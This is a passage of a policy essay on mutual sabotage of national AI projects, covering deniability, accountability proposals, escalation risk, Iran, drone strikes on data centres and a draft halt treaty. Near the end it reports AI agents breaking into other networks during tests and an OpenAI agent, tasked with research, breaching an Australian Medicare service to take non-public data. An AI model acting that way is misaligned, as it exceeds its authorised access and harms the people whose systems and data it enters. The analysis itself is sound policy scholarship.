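Governments have long used a middle course in which the sponsor's identity is fairly obvious but the sponsor never acknowledges it. Cormac and Aldrich call this implausible deniability, and argue that people often confuse being visible with being acknowledged. British officials were drawing a similar distinction in 1964. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody could prove British involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a "deniable" one, there might be good evidence against Britain, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

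Some of these operations depended on the target knowing who was responsible. Egypt's President Nasser knew enough about British operations in Yemen to send the people running them a Christmas card. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. Cormac and Aldrich treat the strike as a warning to Iran that worked only because nobody would believe an Israeli denial.

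State A could use the same method to reduce MAIM's internal conflict. It could alter State B's data and later let State B's intelligence service learn who had done it, without admitting it publicly. State B would understand the message, and its government might avoid a public humiliation that would pressure it to respond.

The message can still be lost or distorted. In the mid-1960s British special forces raided Indonesian territory to deter attacks on Malaysia, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect. Cormac and Aldrich conclude that covert action sends a message only if the target can see and understand it. Engineers or spies would have to pass a hint about a failed training run up to the head of government, and someone along the way might dismiss or exaggerate it.

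Hints also make bluffing easy. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghan fighters. Cormac and Aldrich report that Britain was hinting at more aggressive operations than it was carrying out. State A could similarly let others believe it had sabotaged State B's model when the model had turned out badly for ordinary reasons. State A would seem powerful with little effort, but it would become a target for retaliation over something it had not done.

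Hinting at involvement in an attack is in one respect worse for accountability than complete secrecy. A government gains nothing in public opinion from an attack it keeps completely hidden, but if it hints at its involvement, it can look strong while still refusing to answer journalists and courts or admit that it owes the injured anything. Cormac and Aldrich say that leaders want to "have their cake and eat it", and give the example of President Kennedy, whose approval rating rose to 82 percent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

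Rumour does further damage over time. During the insurgency in Iraq, many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment. Cormac and Aldrich expect implausible deniability to encourage such beliefs and to make covert action less precise, with more unintended consequences. People could similarly come to treat every serious fault at a leading AI company as evidence of a foreign plot.

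### What accountability would require

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a system for holding states to account when they use force preventively. A state that wanted to act would first have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the operation afterwards. The body would judge whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. States that had opposed the action would also have to answer for what they said, and either side could face penalties. If the Council blocked the request, the state could take it to a coalition of democracies that applied similar rules.

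This is much stricter than the existing law of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to inform the Security Council, but the state reports on its own conduct, and the Charter sets no penalty if the report is unfavourable.

Buchanan and Keohane had military action in mind, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States had justified the invasion chiefly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nine months later it had found none and, in their view, had arguably still not shown that it had good reason to believe they existed. A reviewer of AI sabotage can likewise ask whether State B was really close to an intelligence recursion and whether State A had good grounds for thinking so. Both questions are easier to answer than whether a superintelligence would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had intervened.

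MAIM is well suited to the first requirement, that criteria be stated beforehand. A government could publish what counts as a recursion, how certain it must be before it attacks, which attacks it rules out, and who has to approve the rest. It could do this without revealing any operation. Critics could then compare its later conduct with its promises.

Presenting the evidence beforehand is much harder. If State A showed the Security Council its case against State B's project, State B would learn about the planned sabotage and probably about State A's spies. The rule that a state should give notice before taking countermeasures causes the same problem. As a possible compromise, State A could deposit a sealed statement of its evidence and aims with a trusted third party before it acts, and reviewers could open it after a fixed period. This would prevent State A from inventing a better reason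 later. Nobody has tried this with sabotage, and a government might not deposit a statement for an operation it expected to stay hidden.

The great powers could also veto reviews. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would exempt them from the veto. The United States, China and Russia would each have to accept this before they knew whose operation the reviewers would examine first, and none of them has shown much interest in giving up the protection of the veto.

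In later work on drone strikes, Buchanan and Keohane set aside a formal treaty for the time being and proposed an informal arrangement, which they summarized in Just Security, an American forum on law and security. A state would have to give a plausible public reason for a lethal strike within two weeks and accept investigation by an independent ombudsperson. If State A had altered State B's training data, two weeks would be too soon to disclose it, because State B could still restore an earlier copy of its model. A delay of a year or two might keep the operation effective and still let State B, its company and State A's voters learn the truth. If an attack endangers people, such as tampering that might make a model unsafe, State A should have to tell State B as soon as it discovers the danger.

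*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, disputes their argument that preventive force may sometimes be justified. Even if they are right, a fair procedure can lead to an unjust attack. Compensation matters most when a panel follows every rule and still approves sabotage against a company that has done nothing wrong.

Buchanan and Keohane foresaw that a powerful state might promise to pay for its mistakes and then refuse. They suggested that it put money in escrow, where a third party would hold it until the review was over. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in the 1981 agreements that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. For an attack on a data centre, the deposit would have to cover ruined chips, lost work and harm to people who depended on the same power supply. A government that had to set aside several billion dollars before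 an attack might examine its evidence more carefully.

Escrow works only if the attacker takes part. For anonymous sabotage, states with large cyber forces could instead pay into a common fund that compensates victims without first establishing who was responsible. Many countries help the victims of hit-and-run drivers in roughly this way. The fund would help a hospital or a small company that could never identify its attacker. But it would put less pressure on the attacker to be careful, since the other contributors would pay most of the compensation.

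## How sabotage can escalate

A compensation fund could pay for a ruined data centre but would be of little use if the attack led to a war. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental.

In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to go further because it hopes to win or fears losing. For example, State A might fire a missile after its cyberattacks fail. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts as it intended but doesn't realise that its rival will see the action as crossing a line. State A might shut down a power plant as a limited attack on a data centre, while State B sees the shutdown as an attack on a hospital. Accidental escalation results from something nobody in charge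 intended, such as software spreading to the wrong network or an officer exceeding orders.

MAIM's proponents want every government to know the escalation ladder in advance, which should make inadvertent escalation less likely. Knowing the ladder helps much less against accidents.

### What followed past cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have escalated far less often than many people expected. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states and reported in 2014 that only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later counted 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, using an updated version of the data they had compiled with Maness for the book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). The victim replied with a cyber operation of its own within a year in 89 cases, about a third. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such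 as defacing a website, so only about 13 percent of the operations drew a more serious reply in cyberspace.

Nobody has traced a war to any of the 272 operations, but if they were similar and independent, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.1 percent per operation, at the 95 percent confidence level. At a risk of 1 percent each, 70 operations would have about an even chance of causing at least one war (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5). The real risk is probably much lower. But MAIM's proponents expect states to use low-level sabotage repeatedly to communicate, so even a small risk would add up.

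The researchers could also count only operations that had become public. Governments had presumably avoided targets that seemed likely to provoke a violent response, so the record may show mainly that they picked fairly safe ones. A rival's most important strategic project would be a riskier target.

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the attack. In a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described fictional attacks on the United States to American respondents, varying the means and the damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear one, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in magnitude. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, after the cleared land that stops a forest fire. But the respondents were members of the public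 with nothing at stake, and a president advised by generals might decide differently.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to the nature of cyber operations. The operations depend on secrecy and take long preparation, so a government that wants to hit back quickly may have nothing ready. The damage is usually limited. The attacker may also lose a valuable source of intelligence, because the victim closes the way in. These features make cyberattacks poor tools for escalation and sometimes useful for avoiding it. For example, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike at the last moment, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead.

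Cyber operations have occasionally drawn a military response. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, after what it described as an attempted cyberattack. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

Much of the Lonergans' explanation for why cyber operations have rarely escalated depends on cyberattacks being weak. MAIM requires sabotage strong enough to stop a project worth tens of billions of dollars. If states could do that, one of the main reasons escalation has been rare would no longer apply.

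### How secrecy can limit a conflict

Austin Carson, an American political scientist, gives a different reason for restraint in *Secret Wars* (2018). A government may hide its part in a conflict to keep the conflict small, and its enemy may help keep the secret. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence knew about them, partly because it had heard Russian on the radio. Officials in Washington wanted to avoid a larger war, so they kept quiet in case the public demanded action against the Soviet Union. Moscow kept its pilots over territory its allies held, where a crash was less likely to expose them.

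Carson's argument counts in favour of covert sabotage. Secrecy makes it harder for voters to hold their government to account, but it also keeps them from pushing it to retaliate. If State B discovers that State A has spoiled a training run, and neither government says so publicly, State B can accept the loss or respond quietly without looking weak.

But the Korean arrangement worked because both sides knew what was happening. In the first test case, State B thinks its engineers have made a mistake, so the two states share no secret and have no understanding about limits. Once State B finds the altered data, it may not be able to keep the discovery quiet. An AI project usually belongs to a company, whose staff, investors and customers will want to know why a costly model failed. American officials in the 1950s could judge the extent of Soviet involvement by watching where the planes flew,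 but a government that finds one altered data set has no comparable way to tell what else the intruder has touched.

### When leaders think survival is at stake

MAIM concerns a technology that leaders may believe could end their state's independence. Neither Soviet nor American leaders thought their state would cease to exist if it lost in Korea, and the same is true of the leaders in most disputes in the cyber data.

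The nearest experimental evidence comes from a war game about nuclear crises, which Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with 580 players and reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Overconfidence was a greater danger than fear of being vulnerable, because teams with a cyberweapon were tempted into more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams sometimes delegated or automated the decision to launch, which raises the risk of an accident.

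That is a mixed result for MAIM. It suggests that a frightened government does not automatically strike, but also that the arsenal of cyberattacks MAIM's proponents recommend could make its owner bolder.

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about whether survival would be at stake. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or give it a perfect defence. The attacker could not run a realistic test of its plan beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect vital systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the AI race can still deter an invasion, so it has much less reason to risk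 war over a rival's data centre.

Karl Mueller, in the same volume, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, likewise warns of a perceived "imperative to strike first".

Kreps argues in an essay that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress. On this view, a faster and more open race might be safer. MAIM is meant to postpone superintelligence for some years, and if it did so without the inspections its proponents want, it would prolong the period Kreps fears. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A slow race with good inspections could satisfy both of them,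 but covert sabotage slows the race while making it even harder for states to judge each other's progress.

### Iran from Stuxnet to open war

Iran is the longest-running example of what can follow sabotage. Sabotage there was followed by retaliation, more sabotage, a larger nuclear programme and eventually open war, though sabotage did not cause all of this.

In August 2012 malicious software called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Around the same time, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic so that customers could not use them. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, which they said had hit 46 financial institutions.

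The best evidence about motive is a National Security Agency document from April 2013, which The Intercept published two years later. Its analysts described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. They linked Shamoon to a separate cyberattack on Iran's own oil industry four months earlier. Sanctions could also explain both the bank attacks and Shamoon, since in 2012 the United States and Europe were cutting Iran off from oil markets and international banking. Stuxnet was probably one of several causes of the bank attacks, and its connection with Shamoon is looser.

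Iran could not easily damage a comparable American or Israeli plant, so it, or hackers working for it, retaliated against banks and an oil company. An AI developer's government might also retaliate against easier targets, which would bring people with no connection to AI into the dispute.

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20 percent, and enrichment to that level began in January 2021.

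On 11 April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the centrifuges at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached. President Hassan Rouhani called the decision an answer to the saboteurs' malice. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is already done by 60 percent.

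The blackout is the clearest link between sabotage and escalation in the sequence, because Iran responded within days and its leaders said they were responding to the sabotage. But Iran was already enriching to 20 percent, and a larger programme gave it something to trade in the Vienna negotiations. The blackout explains the timing of the step, and probably its size, better than it explains Iran's decision to expand enrichment.

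By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites nine days later. A critic of sabotage can argue that the blackout led to the stockpile and the stockpile led to the bombing. But an attack might well have happened without the blackout, because Israel and Iran had also fired missiles at each other in 2024, Iran's allies had grown much weaker, and talks with Washington were failing.

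A defender of sabotage can argue that it delayed an open attack. American officials reportedly supported Stuxnet partly to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, and about fifteen years passed before anyone bombed it. Nobody can know what would have happened without the sabotage, so neither this view nor the opposite one can be proved. But it is reasonably clear that sabotage did not end the programme or prevent open force, and that Iran responded to one of the most damaging operations by moving closer to a bomb.

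The war that began in 2026 is even harder to blame on sabotage, because the open attacks of 2025 are a much more immediate cause than the sabotage of Natanz's centrifuges and power supply. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). In mid-September, Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) found no sign that the war was letting up.

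### Data centres under fire

Physical attacks on data centres, one rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, were hypothetical until the Iranian retaliation. Amazon confirmed to Fortune (2026) and other outlets that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone that came down near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning that recovery would take a long time.

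In September, Amazon said that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). It had "exhausted every option" for recovering whatever customers in Bahrain had not already moved. Most customers of the Emirati sites had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

Iran hit these commercial facilities during a war, and nothing suggests that it wanted to stop anyone from training an AI model. The strikes still support both sides of the argument about whether attacks would work. A few drones put large data centres out of action for more than six months, a loss that a developer could not easily absorb. But customers who kept copies in another region carried on, as a developer with saved checkpoints and spare chips might.

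The effects also reached beyond the owner of the buildings. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the damage as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar AI ambitions. Now that one government has hit data centres in wartime, others may see them as ordinary targets. That would make a later strike on an AI project seem less extreme to the attacker, though not necessarily to the victim.

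### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance", in which each side is ready to attack at short notice. Any arms race creates some pressure to act early, but AI adds to it because the value of a lead may grow quickly once an intelligence recursion begins. A government that waits a month for better information may therefore act too late.

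Cyberweapons also give an attacker a reason to act quickly, because a hidden way into a rival's network lasts only until the rival replaces the equipment, fixes the flaw or dismisses the insider. Unlike a missile in its silo, a carefully prepared intrusion may no longer be usable after a month of talks. The pressure to use it is greater if the rival has begun to improve its security.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among five catastrophic risks of a race. They doubt that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, and they include carefully designed deterrence among the alternatives to racing.

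Better cyber defence could make that danger worse. Suppose State B uses its newest models to find and close every flaw in its systems, so that State A can no longer alter data or disable the cooling. State A still fears State B's project, but now it must choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Doing nothing would be the better outcome, but a government that expected to lose its independence might strike. The risk of escalation is lowest when milder sabotage works, and a leading AI developer has both the motive and the tools to block it.

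In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, sabotage slowed both sides and settled into what MIRI calls a stable dynamic. If real governments behaved the same way, mutual sabotage might become a lasting problem that neither side would go to war over. MAIM would then have failed as a way to stop a recursion, but it would be safer than its critics fear.

That comfort depends on both sides tolerating the failure. The weaker sabotage proves, the stronger the temptation to punish, so a stable exchange of small attacks could become unstable just as one side neared superintelligence. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of a similar exercise, Intelligence Rising, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They found that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered greatly, and that unexpected crises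 could dramatically change the course of a game. Players reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Because players know that the game will soon end and that nobody will die, these exercises are better at identifying what could happen than at showing how likely it is.

### Two ways to misread a threat

A false intelligence report nearly brought American forces into a confrontation with China in the spring of 2026. The report circulated in the American military during the war with Iran and identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Armed troops prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off, according to the passages of the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*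 (2026).

Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. An analyst at a special operations command had prepared it with the help of an AI chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying.

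The "almost" may exaggerate, because boarding a ship doesn't always lead to fighting and officials caught the mistake in time. But the case resembles the decision that MAIM requires. A government received an alarming report about a rival's secret weapons technology, had little time, and prepared to use force. A mistaken report about an intelligence recursion would be harder to correct, because officials can inspect a ship's cargo, while a recursion consists of software on machines inside a guarded building.

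The opposite mistake is to take an accident for an attack. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases where their software broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Nobody had ordered these intrusions, but to the companies affected they could look much like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal shows how long such a misunderstanding could last. On 19 June 2026, the agent, which had been instructed to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security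 team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, almost three months after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia is a close ally of the United States. If the agent had instead broken into a Chinese AI laboratory that noticed at once, China's investigators would have found that an intruder from a leading American AI company had read files, probed for more and left a small test file behind. They could not have known that the company had not yet noticed. During the three months before an explanation came, they might reasonably have assumed that the United States was preparing sabotage.

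These incidents also give saboteurs a new excuse. A government could blame its attack on a company's runaway agent, and the victim might have trouble disproving it. The more often such accidents occur, the harder it becomes to tell an accidental intrusion from a deliberate attack.

### How the first test case could grow

The first test case begins with the mildest of the four attacks, in which State A secretly alters State B's training data. The table shows one way this could escalate, with both governments believing throughout that they are defending themselves.

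| Move | What State A knows | What State B knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State A alters the data. | It has tampered with the data, but it cannot tell how well this worked. | Its model is weak. The engineers suspect their own mistake. |
| 2. State B trains a new model. | The project continues. State B may be defying a warning or may never have noticed one. | It has fixed what it took for the fault and knows nothing about State A. |
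| 3. State A alters the data again, more heavily, and State B's engineers find the changes. | Its access has suddenly disappeared. | Someone tampered with the data. It suspects State A, and begins to suspect State A of causing older, accidental failures too. |
| 4. State B moves the project to a guarded military site and secretly tampers with State A's own model. | Its rival is hiding the project, which looks like a final dash for superintelligence. Its own model has disappointed. | It has protected itself and replied in kind. |
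| 5. State A uses a cyberattack to wreck the cooling at the new site. | This may have been its last chance. It thinks it has avoided an armed attack because nobody was hurt. | It has lost its chips in an obvious attack, and State A is almost certainly responsible. |
| 6. State B shuts down a power plant that supplies State A's main data centre and a nearby town. A hospital's generators fail and patients die. | A foreign state has killed its civilians. | It expected the generators to work and meant the attack to match the previous one. |
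| 7. State A prepares a missile strike, and State B puts its forces on alert. | State B's forces are getting ready. | State A's forces are getting ready. |

State A's attack on the cooling system is deliberate escalation. State B's reply is partly inadvertent escalation, because State B compares the power plant with the cooling system, while State A compares a dead patient with a broken machine. The generators' failure is an accident. By the seventh move, each government can fear that the other is about to start a war, even if neither wants one.

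Any one act of tampering is unlikely to set off the whole sequence. If each government took the next step half the time, the chance of getting from the first move to the seventh would be one in 64. That is still a large risk to take for a delay of a few months, and State A would take it again with every new operation.

Better information would help most at the second move. State A thinks it has sent a warning, but State B has not received one, and State A then treats State B's ignorance as defiance. If State A had sent a private message at that point, it would have lost its access, but it lost that access at the third move anyway. By the fourth move both governments have partly true evidence of hostility, and a message would be much harder to believe.

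### The first attacker's share of the responsibility

State B shut down the power plant, so it seems natural to hold State B responsible for the patients' deaths. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defend a version of this view in *Causation in the Law* (1959), a study of how lawyers and ordinary people assign causes. They hold that an earlier wrong normally doesn't count as the cause of a later harm if someone else's free, deliberate and informed act came between them. State B had other options and chose one that put a hospital at risk.

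International arbitrators have taken a less forgiving view of the first wrongdoer. In October 1914 Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, in Angola, killed three Germans after a misunderstanding that arose partly because of a poor interpreter. Germany was not at war with Portugal, but its colonial troops attacked Portuguese posts in reprisal. The Portuguese withdrew, and the local population then rose up. In 1928 a tribunal held the reprisals unlawful. It reasoned that a victim should not have to bear losses that the wrongdoer had foreseen merely because the wrongful act caused them indirectly.

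By that standard, much depends on what State A could foresee. It could hardly have predicted that particular generators would fail, but it could easily have predicted that State B would eventually find the tampering, protect its project and retaliate. A government that has published an escalation ladder would find it especially hard to claim surprise, since it has announced that one attack may lead to worse ones.

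Holding State A responsible does not excuse State B. If one person starts a brawl and another draws a knife and kills someone, both can be fully to blame for the death. State B is to blame for endangering the hospital, and State A is to blame for starting, without sufficient reason, an exchange that was likely to lead to such danger.

There is a serious argument against counting the other side's wrongful reactions. If State A must give up a justified action whenever its rival threatens an outrageous response, the most ruthless government will always get its way. The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses a hard example, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Western countries arguably had a just cause for defending the Czechs, but doing so would have risked nuclear war, and Hurka concludes that intervening would have been wrong. The Soviet Union would have shared the blame for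 such a war, but people would still have died in it.

A state resisting an invasion has the best claim to discount its enemy's wrongful reactions, because the enemy forced the choice on it. State A's claim in the first test case is much weaker, because State B has attacked nobody, State A's evidence is incomplete, and State A could speak to State B first. Before it tampers with the data, State A should therefore count nearly all of the foreseeable retaliation against its plan.

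Because State A started the exchange, it also has a duty to be more willing than State B to end it, even if that means admitting the tampering or leaving State B's last attack unanswered.

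## Restraint, resilience and agreed enforcement as alternatives

A state that never starts an exchange of sabotage has no duty to end one, but it still needs a way to respond to a rival's AI project. Sabotage can be a last resort only if milder responses would fail, so those responses need as much scrutiny as MAIM.

### Preparing to absorb an attack

In 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would gather the best intelligence it could on Chinese projects and on AI systems escaping control, and would invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare to absorb an attack by hiding, dispersing and fortifying its AI facilities, building spare capacity, and helping essential services keep running during a disruption.

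Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. But such promises can last. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, despite several armed crises. Governments would have to update a list of AI sites more often, because a commercial data centre can change its work from week to week.

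Frelinger and Mueller rely less on diplomacy. The United States could start their AGI Rideout strategy without China's agreement. The strategy combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Both strategies deal better with the fear of attack or domination than with the fear of losing control of an AI. If a data centre can survive hackers and missiles, outsiders cannot shut it down even when they have good reason to. Mazarr would invest in controlling AI and in detecting failures early, but the decision to intervene would stay with the state that hosts the data centre. Resilient Equilibrium also has an internal conflict, because it depends on knowing what the rival is doing, and American intelligence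 would see less of China's facilities if China hid and dispersed them.

### Whether hardening protects or provokes

Mazarr would harden data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable because a fortified project could provoke an attack. They cite the Cold War limits on missile defence as a precedent. Mazarr draws a different lesson from the Cold War, when each superpower had a secure second strike. Neither could disarm the other by attacking first, so neither had reason to try. Mazarr thinks MAIM does the opposite by keeping each side permanently ready to strike first.

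Nuclear strategists could hold both views because they distinguished between defending cities, which might tempt a country to strike first, and putting missiles in concrete silos, which only ensured that it could retaliate. The ABM Treaty allowed each side a small defence around one missile field.

Hardening a data centre is like protecting a missile silo if the centre mostly serves the economy and ordinary defence, but like shielding a city if it is about to produce a weapon that nobody can counter. Outsiders may be unable to tell which kind of centre it is.

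The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into usable power. Suppose State B makes a breakthrough that State A would need a year to counter. State A can safely leave a fortified data centre alone if State B needs three years to turn the breakthrough into a decisive advantage, but if State B needs only three months, the fortification takes away State A's last chance to act.

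Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through many small steps and at different times in different fields, because even a brilliant discovery has to be tested and manufactured. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an intelligence recursion would bring it about quickly.

Progress in 2026 has been uneven, as Mazarr expects, but not always gradual. OpenAI's agents still fail at some kinds of coding, yet its newest models suddenly got much better at hacking in AISI's tests. Such a jump, even in one field, could frighten a rival. Mazarr accepts that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as the facts, and that crossing a single profound threshold could change the whole assessment.

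### A halt with agreed enforcement

MIRI wants to stop the AI race instead of surviving it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher, compares a world of mutual sabotage threats with three others. In the table, "lock-in" means a permanent, harmful political order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
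| Agreed ability to stop AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They rate the threat of sabotage as carrying less danger of losing control than light regulation, but more danger of war. They rate the halt best, but those ratings assume it is already in place, and they list the difficulty of achieving one separately. They think a sabotage regime stays stable only while states can observe and sabotage each other's projects.

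Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training an equivalent model the same way. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

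A limit on computing would not stay effective by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. After four years, a developer would need 1/81 as many, so a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. MAIM's proponents would leave this research alone unless it became part of a bid for dominance.

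A government that suspects a violation must first raise it with the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The draft's last resort is Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

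### Whether a treaty would need force

*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the usual case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later reject. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, so a treaty would need strong penalties.

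*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint but may race because they distrust each other. If leaders understand the dangers, the fear of conflict may be enough to enforce restraint.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing alone brings only 2.5, because it risks war and loss of control. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint now does better by holding back. If it puts the chance of that restraint at p, holding back brings an expected 3p and racing brings 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so it should hold back only if p is greater than 0.8. Because each state needs to be that sure of the other's restraint, good inspections would help them more than bombers would.

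### Whether the treaty meets the objections to sabotage

An attack under the draft would be much easier to justify than secret, unilateral sabotage. State B would have agreed to a published limit and broken it. Inspectors might have confirmed the violation, and State A would have to explain itself in public, which meets several of the criteria for accountability. Because State B had breached an obligation, State A could also justify a milder operation as a countermeasure.

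The draft is weakest between the two leading powers, where it matters most. The Executive Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. But any member with "credible evidence" may take military action without the council's prior approval, and in an emergency it may skip the milder steps. If China hid a project and blocked an inspection, the United States would again have to judge the evidence alone and decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

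Other protections are also weak. The attacker may delay its public statement until security permits, which could keep an operation on training data secret for a long time. It has to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and it could use that wording to excuse the attack on the power plant in the third test case. A state that had just lost a data centre and denied breaking the treaty would be the least likely to keep its promise not to retaliate, even though the promise would matter most then.

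The treaty could not settle whether force would be legal either. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties. A member might have consented in advance to strikes on its territory, but lawyers would dispute whether that consent still held if its government objected at the time of the strike.

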